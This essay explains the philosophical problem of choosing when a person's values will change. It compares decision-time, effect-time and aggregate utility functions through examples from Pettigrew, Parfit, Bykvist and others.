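# Which Utility Function Should Guide a Choice When Values Change: The One Held at Decision, the One Held at Effect, or a Combination?

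## What is the problem, and when does it arise?

Decision theory studies how a person should choose among options, given what she believes and what she values. According to its standard version, expected utility theory, she should choose the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how much she values a possible outcome. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), point out that for most of its history the theory has assumed that what people want stays fixed. But what people want often changes. When they become parents, move to another country, fall ill or just get older, what mattered to them before may matter less. A choice made before such a change can have most of its effects after it. To apply the theory to that choice, a person has to know which values to use: the ones she has when she chooses, the ones she will have when the effects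 arrive, or some combination.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes an offer that a man called Erik receives from his pension scheme. If he pays in an extra £50 this month, he will get an all-expenses-paid trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety, should he live that long. Erik would love the trip today, but he expects that he would not at ninety. Philosophers say that in such cases his present self and his later self disagree. A "self" here is a person at one time, with the values he has then, and using the term does not imply that Erik is literally two people.

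### Expected utility

Take someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk. The theory lists her *acts* (take it, leave it) and the *states* of the world that matter to her (rain, no rain). The states must exclude one another and between them cover every possibility. She has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, on the supposition that she performs a given act; for each act her credences sum to 1. She also has a utility for each pair of an act and a state, such as carrying the umbrella for nothing in the sunshine. Her utility function is the whole assignment of these numbers to outcomes. The value of an act a is then

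V(a) = Σₛ P(s given a) × U(a and s)

We multiply her credence in each state by the utility of having done a in that state, then add the results. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.3 whatever she does. With the umbrella, she assigns a utility of 6 to a rainy walk and 7 to a dry one. Without it, she assigns 0 to a rainy walk and 10 to a dry one. The total for taking the umbrella is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7, and the total for leaving it is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should leave it at home. If her credence in rain is 0.4, the totals are 6.6 for taking it and 6 for leaving it, so she should take it.

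Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change which option is best. If we double every utility in the example and add 1, the totals at a credence of 0.3 become 14.4 and 15, which are in the same order as before, so the choice is the same. A utility function therefore has no natural zero and no natural unit. Pettigrew compares it with temperature. Bristol at 20°C looks twice as hot as Irkutsk at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 68° and 50°, and the first is no longer twice the second. A change of scale does preserve the order of outcomes and the ratios between gaps. The gap between the walker's best and worst outcomes is ten times the gap between her two umbrella outcomes in both the original and the rescaled utilities.

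This freedom to choose a zero and unit is harmless for one person at one time. It causes a problem when a second utility function is involved, because that function has its own arbitrary zero and unit. A 7 from one self then can't be compared with an 8 from another without a common scale.

### Adding time

The formula above carries no dates. Economists add them by valuing what happens at each moment and summing over moments as well as states:

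V(a) = Σₛ Σₜ P(s given a) × D(t) × u(what happens at time t in s, if the person chooses a)

*Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) calls the two new parts by their usual names, the instantaneous utility function (u) and the discount function (D). Summing over moments is a substantial assumption. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) explains that it makes a person indifferent to how outcomes at different dates are correlated, as long as the odds at each date stay the same. For example, a coin toss between two good years and two bad ones must be worth the same as a toss that decides which of two years is good and which is bad, though many people would prefer one to the other.

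Discounting means giving later effects less weight in a present choice. D is 1 for the present and usually smaller for later times. On what the philosopher Callender calls the Standard Model, a rational person discounts at a constant rate, so if a sweet tomorrow is worth half as much to her as a sweet today, a sweet in two days is worth a quarter as much. Discounting is different from doubting that she will be alive to eat the sweet, which belongs in her credences. Pettigrew shows that such doubt cannot explain much of the impatience people display. Suppose every block of chocolate adds the same utility for someone, and she prefers one block today to two in a week. If fear of dying were her only reason, she would have to believe she had at least a 50% chance of dying within the week.

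Even once D is settled, we still have to choose which utility function to use, as Erik's offer shows. Suppose he gives credence 0.3 to reaching ninety, an ordinary day at that age has utility 0, and giving up £50 now lowers his utility by 2. His present utility function gives the trip 10, and the one he will have at ninety gives it −5. These numbers are made up and assume one scale for both selves. Without a discount, accepting the offer comes to 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 on his present values and 0.3 × (−5) − 2 = −3.5 on his later ones. With a discount factor of 0.8 for age ninety, the totals are 0.4 and −3.2. The discount shrinks the trip's contribution to the total but doesn't determine whether the trip's utility should be 10 or −5.

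The question of how to discount can also arise when values don't change. In the model Pettigrew uses to study discounting, every self values chocolate in exactly the same way, but there is still a great deal to argue about in the choice of D.

So the formula leaves open whose u it contains. One answer is the decision-time utility function, the one the person has when choosing, applied to everything that follows, however far off. Another is the effect-time utility function: what happens at each time counts for as much as it matters to the person at that time. The remaining answer uses an aggregate utility function, a weighted sum of the utility functions she has at different times,

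α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

where, in Pettigrew's version, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Past selves can have a place in this sum as well as present and future ones. Put all the weight on the present self and the decision-time function comes back. The weights can look like discount factors, and one may even borrow reasons for the former from the latter, but a weight attaches to a self's opinion of an outcome and a discount factor to the outcome's date.

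Beliefs also change over a life, but Pettigrew thinks this raises no similar puzzle about P, because credences all have the same aim, getting the world right. A person whose present credences are in good order has already taken account of any evidence she has about what she believed before or will believe later. He sees no such common aim for utilities, at least if values are subjective. Similarly, a group has no complaint against a member who decides for it using her own well-informed beliefs, but it does if she decides using her own tastes.

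### Changes that come anyway and changes the choice brings about

The problem arises when values relevant to a choice change between making it and living with the result, and the ranking of the options changes too. Most decisions do not raise it. The walker's values, for example, will not change between leaving home and the rain starting. Even when a person's values do change, it usually makes no difference which utility function they use, as long as all the functions rank the options in the same order.

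Some changes happen whatever the person chooses. Erik will age with or without the theme park ticket. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can sign a binding agreement for his pension scheme to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities after he retires. He now wants to sign it, but he knows that once retired he will want the money to go to his children. His case seems harder than Erik's because his view of what is worth doing will change, not just what he enjoys. A grave diagnosis, which nobody chooses, may also change a person's values.

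Other changes in values depend on which option the person chooses. Pettigrew's short essay *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) gives parenthood and emigration as examples. People who were fairly indifferent to raising a child can become devoted to parenthood once the child arrives, and research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they join. Edna Ullmann-Margalit called such choices "big decisions", and L. A. Paul calls the experiences they lead to "personally transformative".

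A choice-induced change adds a complication because each option leads to its own later utility function, and the person settles which one she will have by choosing. If the change would happen anyway, "my later values" picks out one function, even if she is unsure what it will be. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes two choice-induced cases. A philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever he takes. Another person is thinking of getting married and knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. The philosopher will be content with either choice and the other person will be sorry about either, so neither can decide just by asking what their later self would prefer.

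### Preferences now about later, and preferences later

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare named the kinds of preference involved in these conflicts. A now-for-then preference is one a person has now about what happens later, and a then-for-then preference is one she will have at that later time about what happens then. (A now-for-now preference is about the present and doesn't create these conflicts.) Erik's wish today to be on a rollercoaster at ninety is now-for-then, and his wish at ninety to stay off it will be then-for-then. In the time-indexed formula, the decision-time function uses now-for-then preferences for the later entries, and the effect-time function uses then-for-then preferences.

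Thomas Nagel's example, which Moreno (2025) discusses, shows how preferences held at decision and at effect can conflict even in an agreeable life. A person wants adventure when young and quiet when old, and at each age lives the way they want at the time. But if the young person also wanted to keep having adventures in old age, that now-for-then preference goes unsatisfied, and it is unclear whether anyone is worse off as a result.

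Hare thought that such preferences should give way. Hajdin (1990) reports in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory* that Hare required everyone to have an overriding present preference for satisfying now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible, which neutralises the now-for-then ones. Hajdin remarks that this requirement can easily look ad hoc. Hare also held a principle, which Allan Gibbard named Conditional Reflection, that might give the same result with less stipulation. On this principle, insofar as a person fully knows what she would prefer in some hypothetical situation, she must now have a matching preference about that situation. As soon as she foresaw her later preferences, her now-for-then preferences would come to match them. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, doubts that the principle holds without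 qualification. He knows that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist, but this does not make him want, now, to cause pain in the event that he becomes one.

Bykvist distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. A bachelor may favour marriage only on the condition that he would still favour it once married. When he learns that he would not, the desire lapses and the conflict ends. Ideals are unconditional. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he becomes dishonest and lazy and no longer cares. Only unconditional now-for-then preferences create a conflict between a person's present and later selves, and an ageing thrill-seeker's wish for rollercoasters is probably conditional.

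### Does the problem disappear if utilities only summarise preferences?

Someone might object that there is no problem to solve, because a person's present utilities already reflect everything she cares about, including how much weight she wants to give to her values at other times. She can therefore decide using her present utilities alone.

Whether this works depends on what utilities are. Pettigrew distinguishes two readings. On the constructivist reading, a person's preference ordering over her options is fundamental, and her credences and utilities are whatever numbers represent it. A theorem guarantees that if the ordering meets certain conditions, she can be described as maximising expected utility. On the realist reading, credences and utilities are real features of her mind, and her preferences follow from them. Strohmaier and Messerli similarly distinguish preferences as mental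 states, which is their own view, from preferences as shorthand for behaviour, which has long been the usual assumption in economics.

Pettigrew concedes that the objection would succeed for a constructivist. He is a realist because he thinks people deliberate by working out what they believe and value, then forming a preference on that basis. He therefore distinguishes *local* utilities, which represent what a self values at a given time, from *decision-making* utilities, which the person should use to choose at that time. Only the decision-time answer makes the two identical for the present self.

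The constructivist response also seems unsatisfying, because it assumes that the person already has an ordering of her options for her utilities to represent. Someone still torn between two careers has no such ordering yet, and telling her that her utilities will represent whichever one she reaches doesn't help her reach it.

### Aneri's choice

In Pettigrew's central example of this problem, Aneri has been offered a place on a police training programme and a post as a conservation officer with her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and would suit her. Police work leaves very little, so she would find it frustrating with her current values. But she knows that people tend to adopt values that fit their work, and that she would probably come to value conformity much more if she joined the police. Police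 work would then suit her slightly better than the conservation job would suit her today.

Pettigrew gives no utilities for the case, so the ones below are illustrative. They assume that all of Aneri's selves share a single scale and that she is certain how each job would affect her, so each act has only one state and there is no sum to calculate. One number represents a whole career, with no discounting.

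| Whose utility function | Conservation officer | Police officer |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now, as she chooses | 7 | 3 |
| Aneri later, if she joins the police | 4 | 8 |
| Aneri later, if she takes the conservation job | 7 | 3 |

All six numbers are local utilities, and the open question is what Aneri's decision-making utilities should be. As in Bykvist's example of the philosopher and the fiddler, she will prefer whichever job she takes to the one she turned down, by a margin of 4 either way.

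The 4 in the middle row is a police officer's rating of a conservation career she never had. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, argues that it does not matter how a person would feel about a life if she were not leading it. If he is right, the 4 can be removed. But anyone who wants to give weight to the police officer's preference between the two careers, and not only to her satisfaction with the one she has, needs to keep it.

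## Can one lasting utility function remove the problem?

Aneri's table has several rows because her utility function seems to change with her job. If a single, unchanging function underlay every row, she could choose with it and would not have to decide which self to follow. Philosophers and economists have looked for such a function in what a person values underneath her changing tastes, in the values she wishes she had, and in a correct standard of value that she changes her mind about.

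### Values that stay fixed while their objects change

In an example from Pettigrew, a friend offers on Monday to bring a man a tub of lemon sorbet or dark chocolate ice cream on Friday. The man enjoys lemon more early in the week but always enjoys chocolate more by Friday, so he should obviously ask for chocolate. Pettigrew thinks that nothing the man values has changed, despite the apparent conflict between his Monday and Friday selves. He values the pleasure of eating equally all week, and only the flavour that gives him the most pleasure changes. Similarly, if £10 buys more than $10 on Monday and less on Friday, someone who wants pounds on Monday and dollars on Friday wants purchasing power on both days.

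One utility function can then rank whole weeks. Lemon on Monday and chocolate on Friday has a higher utility than the reverse, even though both weeks contain the same two tubs, because he gets each one when he will enjoy it most.

Erik's theme park ticket works the same way. He values bodily pleasure now and will still value it at ninety, but by then a rollercoaster will no longer give it to him. If pleasure is what he values, his present self is wrong to give the trip a utility of 10, because that is the utility of a ride today and the trip is decades away. Both selves should give it −5, and Erik should turn down the offer. Pettigrew's brother once made the same mistake as a joke. Told that he might learn to like broccoli, he asked why he would want to, since he would then end up eating it and he hated it.

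In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took this kind of explanation much further. They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". In their model, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, called commodities, such as music appreciation. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it. If an hour of listening gave her one unit of appreciation at age twenty and gives her two at forty, each unit now takes half an hour instead of an hour. She consumes more appreciation because each unit takes less time to produce, while her utility function stays the same.

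Heroin has the opposite effect, because each use makes euphoria harder to produce later. If a user comes to need twice as much heroin for the same euphoria and responds by cutting his euphoria by a quarter, his heroin use still rises by half. In the model, his tastes are constant and he is getting less of what he wants, though an observer might conclude that he has developed a stronger taste for the drug. Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly. An advertisement for jewellery changes how much prestige buyers expect a necklace to bring them, while their desire for prestige stays the same.

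They defend this as a method. They grant that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable, and ask economists to judge the assumption by how much behaviour it explains. But a model with fixed tastes can fit the behaviour of someone whose tastes have changed, so even if the assumption explained a great deal, a person could be wrong to rely on it when planning her life. Strohmaier and Messerli add that heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences are realised, so we should expect it to alter some of them. They also point out that keeping tastes fixed often means assuming extra commodities and extra facts about demand, which can be as arbitrary as assuming a change in taste.

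### Fundamental and derived preferences

To find out whether a change in values is real, we can ask what the changed preference is based on. Strohmaier and Messerli describe someone who has no preference between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left one has won. Her new preference for the left ticket is *derived* from a new belief and a preference she already had, for winning over losing. A *fundamental* preference is not based on any other preference. If we keep asking her to justify her preferences, we eventually reach something she just likes more.

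The switch from lemon to chocolate is a derived change, since a constant preference for pleasure and a belief about which flavour gives more of it today fully explain it. But a change that follows news can also be fundamental. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses her taste for company after learning from a letter that someone she loved has died. Her fundamental preferences changed, because she stopped wanting what she used to want rather than learning that parties are a poor way to get something she still wants.

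If joining the police would only produce a derived change in Aneri's values, she should value something both before and after. Pettigrew finds it hard to say what. His best candidate is getting whatever she endorses at the time. This gives a usable rule, which scores each moment of a career by how well it fits what she endorses at that moment. But this is the effect-time answer in other words and needs the same defence, since the supposedly lasting value has no content until we fill in the values that change.

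Someone following Stigler and Becker might suggest job satisfaction instead. Police training would help Aneri get more satisfaction from conformity, just as practice helps people get more appreciation from music. If satisfaction is all she wants from work, the ice cream reasoning applies and she should pick whichever career will satisfy her most. But if she values self-direction for itself, learning that she could be equally satisfied without it gives her no reason to give it up, just as Bykvist still wishes to stay honest when he imagines being comfortable with dishonesty. A lasting utility function therefore settles choices about pleasures and about things people want for what they bring, such as money, but not choices in which a fundamental preference would change.

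### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they prefer. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss Harry Frankfurt's (1971) example of a drug addict who wants to take his drug but would prefer not to want it. His preference for the drug is first-order, and his preference about that preference is higher-order. In 2006 Ullmann-Margalit suggested that someone facing what she calls a big decision should ask which preferences they would prefer to have.

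Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything he reads, watches and talks about. He would enjoy joking with his friends, but he considers it a waste of time. But he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure his preferences would move towards hers if he spent more time with her. His first-order preferences count against spending that time with her, and his higher-order preference counts in favour. Pettigrew agrees that the higher-order preference gives the right answer here.

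There are two ways to turn this into a rule. Giang could choose whatever will give him the first-order utilities he most wants to have, or he could add up the first-order utilities he might have, weighting each by his second-order utility for having it. Pettigrew thinks the weighted version may be better, but it has a problem because utilities have no natural zero. Suppose that an evening with Gail has a utility of 3 on Giang's present values and 8 on values like hers, while an evening of serious reading has 7 and 5. His second-order utilities are 3 for keeping his present values and 7 for having values like Gail's. The evening with Gail then scores 3 × 3 + 7 × 8 = 65 and the reading scores 3 × 7 + 7 × 5 = 56. Adding 10 to both second-order utilities doesn't change what Giang prefers, but the scores become 13 × 3 + 17 × 8 = 175 and 13 × 7 + 17 × 5 = 176, so the rule now favors reading. Second-order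 utilities alone therefore can't determine the weights.

The simpler rule avoids this difficulty, but it doesn't help if the higher-order preferences change too. Someone who does not want children may be glad that she doesn't, and after having a child she may be glad that she wants to be a parent. She endorses her own preferences at both times, so which preferences she would prefer to have depends on when she is asked. The reverse can also happen, when someone would like to want children but, as a parent, would prefer not to want them. She could appeal to a third-order preference, but that may change as well, and few people have preferences of any higher order. Aneri's case is probably like that of the woman who is glad of her preferences both before and after having a child. Aneri seems content today with valuing some self-direction, and if she became a police officer and came to value conformity,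 she would probably be content with that.

It is not clear why a higher-order preference should prevail, even when it is stable. Pettigrew compares the conflict to one between beliefs. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C must revise one of these beliefs, but consistency alone doesn't determine which. Giang could likewise resolve his conflict by dropping the wish to be more like Gail.

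Defenders of higher-order preferences might reply that they come from reflection, which improves a person's values. Pettigrew accepts that reflection can expose a fault such as a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But if her values are already free of such faults, we need a standard for judging whether reflection improves them, and the answer may depend on whether we judge by the old values or the new ones. Strohmaier and Messerli consider another reply, that people do better when they satisfy preferences they endorse. This is plausible for Frankfurt's addict, but less so for someone who wishes she wanted children, has them and is less happy afterwards. The addict may also be an unusually favourable example, because most of us already think his craving is bad for him. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone who enjoys reality television wishes he preferred Handel,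 and this wish may be mere snobbery.

Higher-order preferences, unlike first-order ones, can still give a person a reason to welcome a change in her values before it happens. If she would hold the same higher-order preference whichever option she took, and has no reason to distrust it, she can use it to decide a case like Giang's.

### One correct utility function

Perhaps there is a fact about what is valuable, and people's values are their opinions about it. Pettigrew calls someone who holds this view an objectivist, and names the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood as a defender of something like it. According to the objectivist, a person's utility for an outcome is the average of the utilities it might objectively have, weighted by her credences:

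U(a and s) = Σₒ P(O is correct, given a) × O(a and s)

The sum covers every utility function O that, as far as the agent knows, might be the correct one. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band and now wants to study particle physics. On the objectivist view, she has changed her mind about how much each is really worth. New parents sometimes say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family, and the objectivist takes this to mean that they learned a fact about what is valuable.

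This would help because people already know how to handle foreseen changes in their factual beliefs. Tomorrow a person will usually know everything she knows today and a bit more, so if she could find out today what she will believe tomorrow, she would do well to believe it now. Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into the *Reflection Principle*, which requires her present credence in any claim to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident now. If she thinks 60% and 70% are equally likely, she should be 65% confident. When she is certain that she will change her credences only by updating on new evidence in the standard way, the principle follows from the laws of probability.

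Pettigrew applies this proposal to Effie, who is twenty and thinking of joining the army. She is indifferent now, but she knows that by thirty she will either greatly admire a soldier's career or think very little of it, whether or not she enlists. She considers two utility functions that might be correct, one giving soldiering 9 and the other giving it 1, with civilian life at 5 in both. Her credence in each is 0.5, so enlisting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, the same as staying a civilian. At thirty she will have a credence of 0.9 in one function and 0.1 in the other. Enlisting will then be worth 8.2 to her if she has come to admire the army and 1.8 if she has not, while civilian life will be worth 5 either way. She thinks the two futures equally likely, so she expects her later self to value enlisting at 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5, which is how she values it today, and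 it makes no difference which self she consults. Pettigrew proves that a person's present valuation always matches the later one she expects if she satisfies the Reflection Principle and thinks that which utility function is correct has no bearing on which state of the world is actual.

The Reflection Principle fails when the later self is not better informed. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space, but he shouldn't start believing it now. We could restrict the principle to later credences that are rational and reached by a rational process. Fernando could then dismiss his later preference for his children over charity as irrational and sign the pension agreement. But he would have to judge that his later view would be irrational, and a retired father who puts his children first might reasonably object.

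The restricted principle also has counterexamples. Fernando's partner, Franklin, wants to support health charities but expects to prefer educational ones by the time he retires. He considers both views reasonable and thinks the change will be reasonable too, even though he won't be any better informed. Beliefs about ordinary facts can change in the same way. If the evidence about a stock market crash permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47, someone might drift from 0.45 to 0.46 without learning anything, and she would have no reason to move to 0.46 in advance.

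An objectivist can handle these cases by treating the later opinion as evidence and asking how reliable it is. Pettigrew illustrates this with an example from the philosophers Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people in a room reason differently about the same evidence. On every question nine of them are right and one is wrong, but nobody can predict which one. One member reaches a conclusion and is therefore 90% confident in it. She then asks another member, chosen at random, who disagrees. The chance of this was 1 in 9 if she is right, and it was certain if she is wrong. The two possibilities now have equal weight (0.9 × 1/9 and 0.1 × 1), so her confidence should fall to 50%. If the other member had agreed, it should have risen to 100%. Franklin can treat his older self like another person in the room. Depending on how good a judge he expects to be at retirement, he may stay with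 health charities, switch to education or end up somewhere in between. In each case he chooses with his updated present credences, as he would on any question of fact.

This is a strong case for objectivism. It gives a complete procedure and explains why we regard some foreseen changes in values as learning and others as corruption. But it supports deferring to foreseen later values only when something makes them more likely to be correct. Aneri expects police work itself to make her value conformity more. If it would do so to the same extent whether or not conformity is really worth more, her expectation is no evidence about what conformity is worth, and she should not change her credences.

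Pettigrew's main objection is that the view requires too many facts about value. He accepts some, such as that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratch on his finger. But he finds it extremely implausible that there are also facts about how self-direction ranks against conformity, a life among books against a life in nature, and physics against playing in a band, and about how the sizes of these gaps in value compare. A single correct utility function would need all of these facts, because expected utility depends on how far apart the options are in value as well as on their order.

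An objectivist could reply that many of these lives are equally good. But if police work and conservation were exactly equal in value, a pay rise of £1 a year would make either job the better one, and hardly anyone thinks the comparison is that precise. She might instead accept that several utility functions are correct, or at least permissible. A person could then ignore any later self whose values fell outside the permissible range, which would leave fewer disputes between selves. But Aneri's two utility functions differ only slightly in their regard for conformity, so both would probably be permissible, and she would still have to decide which one to use.

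## What speaks for using the values held at the time of decision?

The simplest answer to Aneri's question is that she should use the utility function she has now. On this rule, a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and takes both her credences and her utilities from the time of choice, marked here with a 0:

V(a) = Σₛ P₀(s given a) × U₀(a and s)

Aneri now gives the conservation job 7 and police work 3, so if only her current values count, she should take the conservation job, even though she would give police work 8 if she became a police officer.

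Her later values can still affect the result, to the extent that she now cares about them, because she is rating the police career as it would really turn out, including the fact that she would come to like it. If she gave it a 3 because she imagined thirty years of frustration, she rated the wrong outcome and should rate it again. If the corrected figure is 5, she should still choose conservation, but if her later contentment matters enough to her now to bring the figure above 7, she should join the police. In what follows, 3 is the corrected figure.

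### Means and ends

One argument for the rule is that decision theory is meant to help a person find the option most likely to bring about what she already wants. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* describes instrumentalism as holding that our choice of means to our ends can be more or less rational. If Aneri chose by the police officer's values, she would be choosing means to ends she doesn't have. If she thinks those ends deserve some support, then supporting them is one of her present ends, and her present utilities should reflect it. How much she ought to care about her later selves is then a question for ethics rather than decision theory, just as it is with how much she ought to care about her sister.

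This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the ends a person "has" are the ones she has now, which is the point in dispute. People who favour the effect-time utility function also think that choosing is a matter of finding means to ends, and they disagree only about which ends. The argument does show that a later end can't motivate Aneri to act unless she cares about it now, either directly or through some principle she accepts, but it leaves open whether she ought to care.

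### Counting later values twice

A second argument is that combining present and later utilities counts the later ones twice. Suppose a woman is choosing where to live when she retires. Going by her present tastes alone, she would give a flat in town 9 and a house by the sea 3. But she expects to prefer the sea when she is old, and she wants her older self to enjoy her home, so she adds 3 to the house. Her present utilities are now 9 for the flat and 6 for the house. Her older self will give the flat 4 and the house 9. (These numbers are made up and assume a common scale.)

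On the decision-time rule, she should choose the flat. If she averages her present and later utilities equally, the flat gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5 and the house gets 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5, so she should choose the house. But this counts her older self's love of the sea twice in the house's total, first in the 3 points she added out of concern and again in the 9. Without those 3 points, the house gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6, which is less than the flat's 6.5.

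Someone who favours combining utilities can avoid the mistake by leaving concern for other selves out of the utilities being combined. Pettigrew's distinction between local and decision-making utilities allows this, provided that the local ones record only what each self values for its own time of life. So the argument counts only against combining utilities that already include concern for other selves. Defenders of the two rules still disagree about what determines the weight given to the woman's older self. On the decision-time rule, it depends on how much concern the woman actually feels for her, which could be none. On an aggregate rule, the older self has a weight whether or not the woman feels any concern for her.

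### Parfit's present-aim theory

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a more ambitious defence of using present values. His present-aim theory has three versions. On the Instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires, leaving aside desires for mere means. The Deliberative version instead uses the desires he would have at the time of acting if he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences. The Critical version adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that others may be rationally required.

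Parfit argues for the third version, the Critical one, by imagining a man who cares about pain in the normal way except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about time or about himself, so we cannot criticise him under the first two versions. Parfit thinks he is plainly irrational and so prefers the Critical version. The decision-time rule accepts a person's utilities as they are, so it is closest to the Instrumental version.

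The present-aim theory's main rival is the self-interest theory, on which a person has most reason to do what would be best for himself over his whole life. In the version relevant here, what is best for him is what best fulfills all the desires he will have during his life, with future desires counting as much as present ones. A defender can argue that reasons extend over time, so if someone will have a reason to want something in twenty years, he has a reason now to help bring it about.

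Parfit replies by asking how the self-interest theorist would answer someone even more impartial, who thinks each of us should give everyone's desires equal weight. The theorist will say that he is asking what *he* has reason to do, and that he can rationally ignore desires that are not his, so he accepts that reasons can be relative to a person. But someone making a choice is also asking what he has reason to do *now*. If he can ignore desires that are not his, why can't he now ignore desires that are not his now? "I" picks out a person as "now" picks out a time, and Parfit thinks a theory should treat them alike. He calls this the appeal to full relativity. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick came close to it when he said that if an egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, he may also ask why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater future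 one.

The self-interest theory is open to objections from two more consistent views, because its defender favours himself over other people but doesn't favour any time over another. If he argues that it can't matter when someone has a desire, an impartial moralist can add that it can't matter who has it either. If he insists on his own point of view, a present-aim theorist can insist on his own present point of view.

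Parfit claims that reasons can be relative to a time, which allows Aneri to give her present values special standing. He also makes the stronger claim that we should reject any theory on which reasons are relative to persons but neutral between times. Someone who agrees with Sidgwick that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental" can reply to the stronger claim that moments, unlike people, don't have reasons. Parfit himself grants that the analogy between "I" and "now" is only formal and that times do not resemble people. His answer depends on his view of personal identity, which he defends later in the book. On that view, no deep fact unites the parts of a life.

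The appeal is strongest against anyone who gives all her selves equal weight simply because they are all hers. It is weaker against a rule that gives a later self more weight the more closely it is linked to the present one, because that rule already singles out the time of choice by measuring the links from that time. The appeal has no force against someone who thinks that reasons are never relative to a person.

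### Holding a value

Parfit has another argument, which applies to values and ideals but not to mere likings. He uses Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. On the self-interest theory, the young man should not sign a radical petition if it might seriously embarrass his conservative older self, unless an impartial calculation favours signing. Under this theory, he may give his later values less weight because he might never come to hold them, but not because he finds them contemptible.

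Parfit thinks it is indefensible to give our past or future ideals the same weight as our present ones. He argues that if we believe that ideals can be more or less justified, then to hold one is to think it better justified than the alternatives, and nobody can give equal weight to what he thinks justified and what he thinks worthless. He compares this to belief, where a person can say that something is true although she used not to believe it or may stop believing it, but can't honestly say that it is true although she doesn't believe it now.

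If the young man expects to grow wiser, his later ideals deserve more weight than his present ones. But if he can already predict a particular change of mind and thinks it will be an improvement, he has in effect changed his mind. If he expects his judgement to decay, he will stick to what he believes today. In both cases he acts on his present view of what is worth doing, much as an objectivist treats later opinions as evidence and then decides with present credences.

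Another worry is that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are the right ones. Parfit takes this worry seriously and doesn't claim to settle it, but he points out that it applies just as much to other people's values. If the young man has no reason to trust his present ideals over his later ones, he has no reason to trust them over those of anyone else equally likely to be right. The worry would therefore lead him to weigh the values of all reliable judges, rather than only those of his present and later selves.

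How much this helps Aneri depends on what she thinks of the police officer's values. Parfit notes that people can lose a desire without deciding that its object is worth less. He wanted above all to be a poet from the age of seven to twenty-four, and later lost that desire in this way. If Aneri thinks the police officer would be wrong to care so little about self-direction, she has good reason to stand by her present values. But she already values conformity a little more than self-direction, and she may well see the officer's view as another reasonable way to balance the two. In that case, this argument gives her no reason to prefer her own.

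### The nineteenth-century Russian

The best-known example of someone acting on present ideals against later ones is Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian. A young socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me", and asks her to think of the man who has lost them as a corrupted later self. She promises, but in middle age he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise.

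Under the decision-time rule, he should sign. Suppose he has a credence of 0.6 that his ideals will fade, and that giving the land away has a utility of 10 for him now and keeping it has 0. If he does nothing, the peasants get the land only if his ideals survive, so the expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If he signs and his wife keeps her word, it is 10, minus any disutility of the arrangement itself. His later wish to keep the land affects the calculation only because it could stop the peasants from getting it.

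Parfit is mainly interested in the wife. Normally, someone who has received a promise can waive it, just as troops should obey a general's latest order even if he earlier told them to ignore any later one. We make exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked us to keep from him. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. If his wife still feels bound, Parfit says, it must be because she made her promise to the young man she married and thinks that he has, in a sense, ceased to exist. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) replies that the case is more complex than Parfit envisages and that Parfit's world might be far harder to live in than he allows. The decision-time rule doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because the young man can sign while fully expecting to be the person who regrets it.

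The case supports the claim that a person may knowingly act against his later preferences. Many people will admire the young man, and few would call him irrational for failing to weigh a landowner's wishes equally with his own. But the wish he frustrates is for wealth, and we would probably feel differently if he were condemning his older self to years of pain.

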